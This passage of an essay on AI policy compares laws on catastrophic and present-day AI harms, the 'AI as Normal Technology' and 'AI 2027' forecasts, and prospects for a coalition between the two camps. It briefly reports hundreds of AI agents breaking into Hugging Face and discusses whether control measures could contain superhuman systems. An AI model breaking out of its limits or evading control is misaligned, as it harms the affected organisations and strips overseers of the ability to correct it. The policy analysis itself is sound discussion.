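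China's public statements in 2025 had a different tone. In July, three days after the American plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and warned against leaving the technology to a few countries and companies. In August the government set a target of 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. That target is meant to spread existing AI through the economy and has little to do with building a superintelligence first. Official statements are a limited guide to intentions, though, since a government that is behind in a race has good reason to recommend cooperation.

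In September 2026 President Trump used both kinds of language. He told reporters that "Whoever wins with AI wins" and called talk of an AI apocalypse a hoax, according to a Salon opinion piece on why cooperation with China isn't a bigger consideration. He also argued that reining in AI would only help China. But on 25 September, after he met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, although Reuters reported that Beijing valued the American choice of words.

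An incident channel is roughly what we would expect from the second version of the model, because it gives each side some way to find out what the other is doing. It doesn't commit either side to stop. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed four days later, has no legal force, and Trump had just said that the country would not be "putting on brakes". Security officials gained a role, as in Britain. In October Trump chose his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington state, reported in November that American intelligence agencies screen new models before release, under a voluntary arrangement with the developers.

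Within a few days, "super intelligence" was the term for both a promise by companies to police themselves and talks with the country's main rival, under a president who was still urging Americans to win. The word evidently doesn't determine which policy follows. The critics are right that belief in AI's power encourages competition, but executives and investors who promise miracles spread that belief at least as well as people who warn of extinction. The September talks followed a summer of break-ins and a month of warnings. The warnings did not prevent the talks, though they may not have caused them either, since trade negotiations were going on at the same time.

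### Laws on catastrophe and on present-day harms

Bareis and colleagues cite critics who think that bills about catastrophe have steered the American debate towards speculative threats. Their main example is SB 1047, the Californian bill on the largest models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024, not in August as Bareis and colleagues write. The bill got most of the headlines that month, but the AI laws that passed were about present-day harms. By his office's count, Newsom signed 17 laws on generative AI in the 30 days before the veto, several of them on deepfakes.

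The table continues the comparison, with the date on which each measure became law or began to apply.

| When | Mainly about catastrophic risk | Mainly about present-day harms |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | He signs 17 laws on generative AI |
| February 2025 | | European bans on social scoring and some other uses begin to apply |
| May 2025 | | The Take It Down Act makes it a US federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including deepfakes |
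| August 2025 | European duties for general-purpose models begin to apply | |
| September and October 2025 | California passes SB 53 | California passes SB 243 on companion chatbots, and the governor vetoes a ban on AI-only firing decisions |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | |
| 2026 | Illinois passes SB 315 | California adopts a ban on AI-only firing decisions, and the European Union bans AI tools for making intimate images of people without consent |

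Lawmakers have passed laws on catastrophic AI risk and on present harms at about the same pace. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. California's SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and to remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine. California's lawmakers passed laws on both catastrophic risk and present harms within a few weeks. Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes, but it has passed no comparable law on catastrophic risk after three years of warnings about extinction.

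European Union rules on AI address both present-day concerns and existential risk. All developers of general-purpose models must document their models and respect copyright, which is a present-day concern. Only the makers of the most powerful models must assess "systemic" risks, and the code of practice for those companies includes loss of control among them. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the code. Warnings of existential risk influenced the text of a rule in this case, but most of the law is about other things.

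Two events look more like distraction. The ban on AI-only firing decisions failed in California two weeks after SB 53 succeeded. The European Union also postponed its duties for high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants, borrowers and welfare claimants, from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now begin in December 2027, and for some systems in August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models had already started. This delay may outweigh every gain in the right-hand column when measured by the number of people affected.

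Fear of extinction doesn't explain either event well. Newsom objected that the firing bill was too broad, and employers had lobbied against it. The European Commission wanted to reduce the burden on business, and the technical standards companies needed for compliance were late. Both decisions fit the same pattern as Vance's speech and Trump's orders to limit state regulation of AI, which TVW also mentions. Leaders who feared falling behind economically weakened rules on discrimination, and many of them also dismissed warnings of catastrophe. If anything has crowded out present-day harms in lawmaking, economic competition is a more likely cause than fear of extinction.

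### What the dates cannot settle

The comparison has the same limitation as the counts of news stories, since nobody knows what these legislatures would have passed without the extinction warnings. Committee staff who spent the summer of 2024 on SB 1047 might otherwise have worked on bias or chatbots, but the warnings may also have helped other AI bills pass.

A comparison between American states would come closer to an answer, though it could also mislead. Suppose ten states debated a bill on catastrophic risk, and over the same two years their average number of laws on present-day harms rose from two to five, while the average in the other forty rose from one to three. The debate appears to have added one law, since the first group gained three and the second gained two. But the states that debate such bills are likely to be ones such as California and New York, with large staffs and many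 technology companies, and they might have gained four laws without the debate. In that case the debate would have reduced their average gain by one law.

Counting laws also gives each one equal weight. One well-enforced rule on hiring software could matter more than ten laws about labels on synthetic videos, and a law with no budget for inspectors may change nothing. Committee records would be better evidence, because they can show whether a chair dropped a bill on bias to make time for one on catastrophe. In California, different senators wrote SB 53, SB 243 and the firing bill, so work on one is less likely to have held up the others. The bills could still have competed for time on the legislative calendar and for the governor's signature.

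## Whether one agenda can serve both concerns

When governments began to compete for AI investment, people who fear extinction and people who fight AI's present-day harms both lost influence. Several writers have since asked whether the two groups should press for the same laws. Organisers use "big tent" for a movement that admits people with different reasons for joining, and "small tent" for one that takes only people who share a core belief. Here, that belief would be that superintelligence may soon kill everyone. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, complains that the AI thinkers around San Francisco have moved from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" politics.

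### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the fullest alternative to the extinction warnings in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They think both optimists and pessimists picture AI as something like a separate species, autonomous and potentially superintelligent, and they reject that picture. They hold that people can keep control of AI without "drastic policy interventions".

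Their main reason is that a technology changes society only as fast as people adopt it. Suppose a model reads X-rays better than any radiologist. Before a hospital can rely on it, a regulator has to approve it, insurers have to decide who pays for its mistakes, and doctors have to learn when to overrule it. That takes years, which gives people time to notice failures and correct them.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the extinction camp about more than this suggests. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote in October 2026 that societies badly underinvest in protection against catastrophe. Their first example is a 2019 report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank, which warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5 percent of the world economy. It put the cost of adequate preparation at one or two dollars per person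 per year in most countries. In 2019 the world had about 7.7 billion people and an economy of about $88 trillion, so two dollars each would have cost about $15 billion a year, and the loss would have been about $4.4 trillion:

15 billion / 4.4 trillion = 0.0034

The money would pay for itself if it prevented one such pandemic about every 290 years, even without counting the lives saved. Yet governments never carried out most of the recommendations that at least 11 high-level panels have made since the 2009 flu pandemic.

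Advocates of a low bar apply the same form of calculation to extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor accept it for pandemics, which have a record of past cases, but reject it for extinction by AI, which has none.

The two sceptics say that cybersecurity is in a worse state, because the profession has no habit of modelling catastrophes. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, won't insure against severe attacks by states. Narayanan told his Princeton students five years ago that cascading failures could take down essentially the whole internet for a long time. So the sceptics think Dario Amodei's claim that swarms of agents might take over the entire internet is somewhat exaggerated but deserves study. They also take accumulative risk seriously, citing chatbots that answer questions about the news and so deprive newspapers of readers.

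They reject extinction by AI as a basis for policy, along with longtermism. They also object to describing problems such as bioterrorism as AI alignment problems, because they see AI as an amplifier of existing dangers. Depending on the framing, a government could press companies to train models that refuse questions about viruses, or it could require firms that sell synthetic DNA to check every order for dangerous sequences. The check would work whether the attacker had learned from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague.

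Narayanan and Kapoor state their demands most clearly in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, a September 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology. They tell the safety community that better alignment alone would not prevent another break-in like the one at Hugging Face. They tell cybersecurity practitioners, many of whom blamed plain negligence, that known methods would have stopped that attack but that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want funding for research on control, for turning the results into usable tools, and for organisational changes that make companies use those tools. They think standards for how companies govern themselves should be a key way to slow frontier AI development.

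### Replies from people who expect superintelligence

*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, forecasts that progress will speed up dramatically once AI systems automate AI research. This is a strong reply to the argument about adoption, because a company that uses its own models to design better ones needs no approval from a hospital or an insurer. The barriers that slow AI elsewhere would hardly apply at the point where speed matters most. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such systems would still need data and feedback from the real world. Nobody has yet observed a research process with no human in it, so the evidence can't settle the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded, though, that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement.

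The other reply concerns control. *AI 2027* agrees that monitoring, restricted access and similar measures can contain today's systems, but predicts that they will fail as AI becomes superhuman. Controls designed by people may not hold systems that think faster than people do. In September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor were still cautiously optimistic that control could keep pace if it is funded.

A commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that "normal technology" brings to mind smartphones and autocorrect. The objection is fair, because a politician who hears only the phrase could conclude that nothing needs doing. Another participant recalls Narayanan saying that he would change his view significantly if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. A test that a sceptic names in advance is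 useful, although people could argue for a long time about whether the agents of 2026 pass it.

### What the authors of the rival works agreed

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, held a two-day workshop where participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted a statement with three of the *AI 2027* authors, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, and with the two sceptics. They published it that November as Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

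Much of it depends on "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can do virtually everything humans can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. They listed 11 points of agreement, which the table groups by subject.

| Subject | What both sides agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI | AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists, which probably won't happen before 2029. If it came within a decade, life would not be normal | When it will come. The *AI 2027* authors gave median years of 2030, 2033 and 2035. The sceptics expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years |
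| Tests and everyday tasks | AI may soon match experts on most existing benchmarks and still fail to book a flight reliably in 2029 | How much test scores reveal about real work |
| Effect on the economy | AI will matter at least as much as the internet, and its spread through the economy is generally good | Whether something far bigger follows quickly |
| Alignment | It is unsolved, and people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls could hold a superhuman system |
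| Critical systems | AI should not run nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions on its own | Whether people could safely hand over such powers later |
| Oversight | Outside audits, openness about safety measures, stronger whistleblower protection and more expertise in government are all worth having | Nothing on the principle, though they gave few details |
| Self-improvement | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it | Whether it would lead to an explosion in ability or stall for lack of real-world data |

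Some of the forecasts soon looked doubtful. Both sides expected that, before strong AGI, AI would mostly work as a tool and could not operate on its own for long periods. Eight months later, hundreds of agents spent a July weekend breaking into Hugging Face. Both sides also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, which OpenAI's mathematical papers of October 2026 already put in doubt. The policy points have held up better because they never depended on the forecasts. For example, a rule that outsiders must be able to inspect a company's systems makes sense even if agents are clumsy tools, and the case for it is stronger if they are more capable.

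The statement is weak as a settlement between the two sides because all its signatories study the future of AI, and they disagreed about how fast it will change the world. No trade union, civil rights group or campaigner for benefit claimants took part. The proposed ban on AI running government decisions would protect someone wrongly accused of welfare fraud, but the statement doesn't cover pay, copyright or surveillance.

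In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) tried the same thing for RAND at the level of grand strategy. They argue that humanity can benefit from AI only if people retain real influence over their lives in a world with AI, and if rival powers keep the peace well enough for people to build that world. Hardly anyone in either camp would disagree, but a legislator couldn't decide how to vote from principles this general.

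In "Two Paths for A.I." (*The New Yorker*, 2025), Joshua Rothman compared *AI 2027* with "AI as Normal Technology" and argued that specialists owe the public a position it can act on. A voter who hears from one expert that AI resembles the internet and from another that it may end the world has good reason to do nothing. But specialists can't meet this obligation by settling on a position halfway between the two. In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why a middle ground with *AI 2027* is hard to find, and note how difficult it is to understand one worldview when you are committed to another. The joint statement suggests a better way to give the public something to act on: specialists can publish the measures that make sense under either forecast while still disagreeing about the forecasts.

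### Five policies

Only some policies pass that test. In the table below, the second column is for people who mainly fear existential risk, and the third is for people who put documented harms first, including the two sceptics.

| Policy | Existential risk first | Documented harms first |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | For, as an early warning of agents that break out of their limits | For, as a record of fraud, wrongful refusals and harm to chatbot users |
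| Whistleblower protection | For, so that staff can reveal dangerous shortcuts | For, so that staff can reveal bias or stolen data |
| Outside audits | For, to find dangerous abilities before release | For, to check companies' claims about their products |
| Limits on open-weight models | Many for, because nobody can recall a released model | Narayanan and Kapoor against, because limits concentrate power, though some campaigners against deepfakes may want them |
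| A halt to frontier training | Divided between a halt and a race by the most careful company | Narayanan and Kapoor against, and others doubtful that it would touch products already in use |

Incident reporting is the easiest of the five to agree on in principle, but the first difficulty is defining an incident. Suppose a law covered only events that cause at least $1 billion in damage. Software that wrongly took $1,500 from each of 100,000 benefit claimants would cost them $150 million, so nobody would have to report it. The attack on Hugging Face probably wouldn't have to be reported either, since it did no known harm to ordinary people. Both camps would therefore want a lower threshold and a requirement to report near misses as well as damage.

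Each camp has its own whistleblowers, and a law that protects only reports of illegal acts would have been little use to either Timnit Gebru or Jacob Coxon. Some obstacles are not legal. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has long warned of extinction in his newsletter, says in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that current staff at AI companies stay quiet mostly because of cultural pressure, and sometimes because they lack permission to speak.

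Outside audits appeal to both camps, but they want auditors to look for different things at different times. Someone who tests for bias needs records of decisions about real applicants, which exist only once a customer has used the software. Someone who tests for hacking or biological skills needs the model before release, with its safeguards off. A regulator with a small budget would have to choose between them, so here the two concerns do compete. Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on organisation eases the conflict a little. An auditor could check whether anyone at the company reads the agents' logs and has the authority to stop a run, which matters for both kinds of harm.

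Limits on open-weight models divide the camps. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, anyone can download it, run it and remove its safeguards. If the model later turns out to help people make a virus, the company can't take it back, so people who fear a single irreversible mistake want to stop such a release.

In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist whose family remembers life under an Egyptian dictatorship, thinks the greatest risk is that a few companies or governments control AI. He also argues that broad access gives defenders the tools to secure their own sites. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in a 2025 paper that governments could hardly enforce limits on access, and that such limits would leave society dependent on a few providers. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026)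 argues that fear of superintelligence is already making AI less transparent and more consolidated.

The argument about defenders is stronger for some dangers than for others. A bank that finds a hole in its software can repair it within hours, but nobody can immunize eight billion people that quickly. Naam also says he would change his mind if a model by itself could pose a material extinction risk. Even Evan Hubinger, who expects worse to come, doesn't think current models do. So Naam could in theory accept a limit on a single later model that fails a test, and the dispute would then be about who runs the test. He would be unlikely to trust the large companies to do it, since they would benefit when a competitor's model failed.

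A halt to frontier training divides people more deeply, including those who fear superintelligence. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, a post on one of that community's forums, separates people who want to race to superintelligence safely from people who don't want to race at all. Buterin and Scott Alexander disagree along the same line. By Buterin's account, Alexander opposes the idea that worried employees should resign at once and warn the world, and would rather keep open a plan in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI first, use their lead to make it safe, and release it just before a reckless rival catches up. Buterin thinks this is equivalent to the openly nationalist plans of other technologists, because both rest on the claim that "we are the good guys" and should therefore accelerate.

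A small model with invented numbers shows why audits unite people and a halt separates them. Let *p* be the probability that superintelligence is near and that the policy would help against it. Suppose audits cost 1 point, prevent 5 points of harm if AI stays normal and prevent 50 if it doesn't. A halt costs 100 points in lost benefits, prevents nothing if AI stays normal and prevents 2,000 points of harm if it doesn't. The expected gains are

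audits: 5(1 − *p*) + 50*p* − 1 = 4 + 45*p*

halt: 2,000*p* − 100

Audits are worth having whatever *p* is, but the halt is worth having only if *p* is above 5 percent. Two people who agree about every cost and benefit will therefore vote differently on the halt if one puts *p* at 1 percent and the other at 20. Different costs and benefits would move the threshold, but any policy that is expensive and useful in only one of the two futures will have a threshold. A union that expects AI to take its members' jobs might also count a halt as a gain in the normal future, and so support it at a much lower *p*.

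The first three policies would also help anyone who wants a halt later. Governments can't enforce a limit on training without knowing who is training what, and they would learn this from reports, whistleblowers and auditors. A sceptic can back these measures without accepting a halt, though one who fears needless coercion may worry that they would make a halt easier to impose.

### Whether a coalition blurs the warning

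People who want lawmakers to hear that AI may kill everyone can object that a broad coalition's joint demands include only what all its members accept, and not all of them accept that claim. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares gives California's vetoed SB 1047 as an example of what caution produces. He had advised the bill's drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to demand rules with real force, and he says the resulting bill more or less required companies to file annual safety reports. Its moderation did not end the largest companies' opposition, but a blunter bill might never have passed the legislature, so the veto doesn't show that Soares was right.

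A related objection is that voting for a shared measure may not lead a lawmaker to support stronger ones later. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* describes the stages a policymaker goes through, from knowing that serious people see a problem, to being convinced of existential risk, to pushing for safety and finally leading the effort. A lawmaker who votes for audits because of fraud may not have moved through these stages at all. If supporters of a halt then call a vote, they will find allies who were never convinced of the existential risk that motivates it.

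There is some evidence that bluntness works. Mowshowitz reports that Representative Greg Casar became convinced of existential risk by reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and that after Coxon's resignation about six members of Congress came to a meeting Soares had planned with one. Both anecdotes come from allies and involve lawmakers who had just lived through a month of alarming news. Mowshowitz also cites the pollster David Shor, who found that the salience of AI had risen as much in a week as in the whole previous year, but AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. At that rank, a movement of people who expect superintelligence would have little influence on an election and would need the support of voters who care about something else.

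Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* criticises the movement's insularity. For years its members favoured long technical posts and private meetings over talking to ordinary voters, and the article suggests that they may now have to give up some control of their story. But a comment on *The Dial of Progress*, an online essay, calls large movements "dumb" and hard to aim, when the danger may require very specific measures. It is much easier to rally a crowd to stop a data centre than to limit the computing power used in a single training run.

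The best reply to these objections is that people can support the same law for different reasons. Kokotajlo gave up none of his views by signing the joint statement, which records the year by which he thinks strong AGI is as likely as not. Concerns start to blur when allies adopt a common message, and the Future of Life Institute's *Keep The Future Human* (2026) comes closer to that. Written for a gathering in New Orleans in January 2026, it describes a "race to replace" people as creators, carers and companions, then in most jobs and in positions of authority. This gives lost work, lonely children and loss of control a single cause, so a parent or a union official can support the message alongside someone who fears a takeover. It also makes extinction easy to miss. That is less of a problem for the institute, which warns about extinction prominently elsewhere, than it would be for a smaller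 group whose only public statement was the shared one.

Allies may still disagree about what to give up in bargaining, which the reply doesn't address. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte presented a draft of the Great American AI Act. Leicht explains in *The Flood* that it would create a federal version of the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI, make them easier to enforce and strengthen the government's testing center. In exchange, it would override many state laws on AI. Someone who mainly fears extinction might accept that trade, but campaigners against present-day harms, who have won most of their US victories in the states, could lose years of work.

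Party politics may widen the gap between safety advocates and campaigners against current harms. Second Thoughts' *A Coalition For The Future* warned in November 2025 that people who share an understanding of AI could split into factions in the coming political fights, with safety advocates joining a general movement for regulation and campaigners against current harms joining people hostile to technology. So far this sorting is incomplete. The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* found that populists on the left and right, who agree on little else, both want to rein in AI. A coalition between the two camps would first need each to promise not to support a bill that cancels the other's laws.
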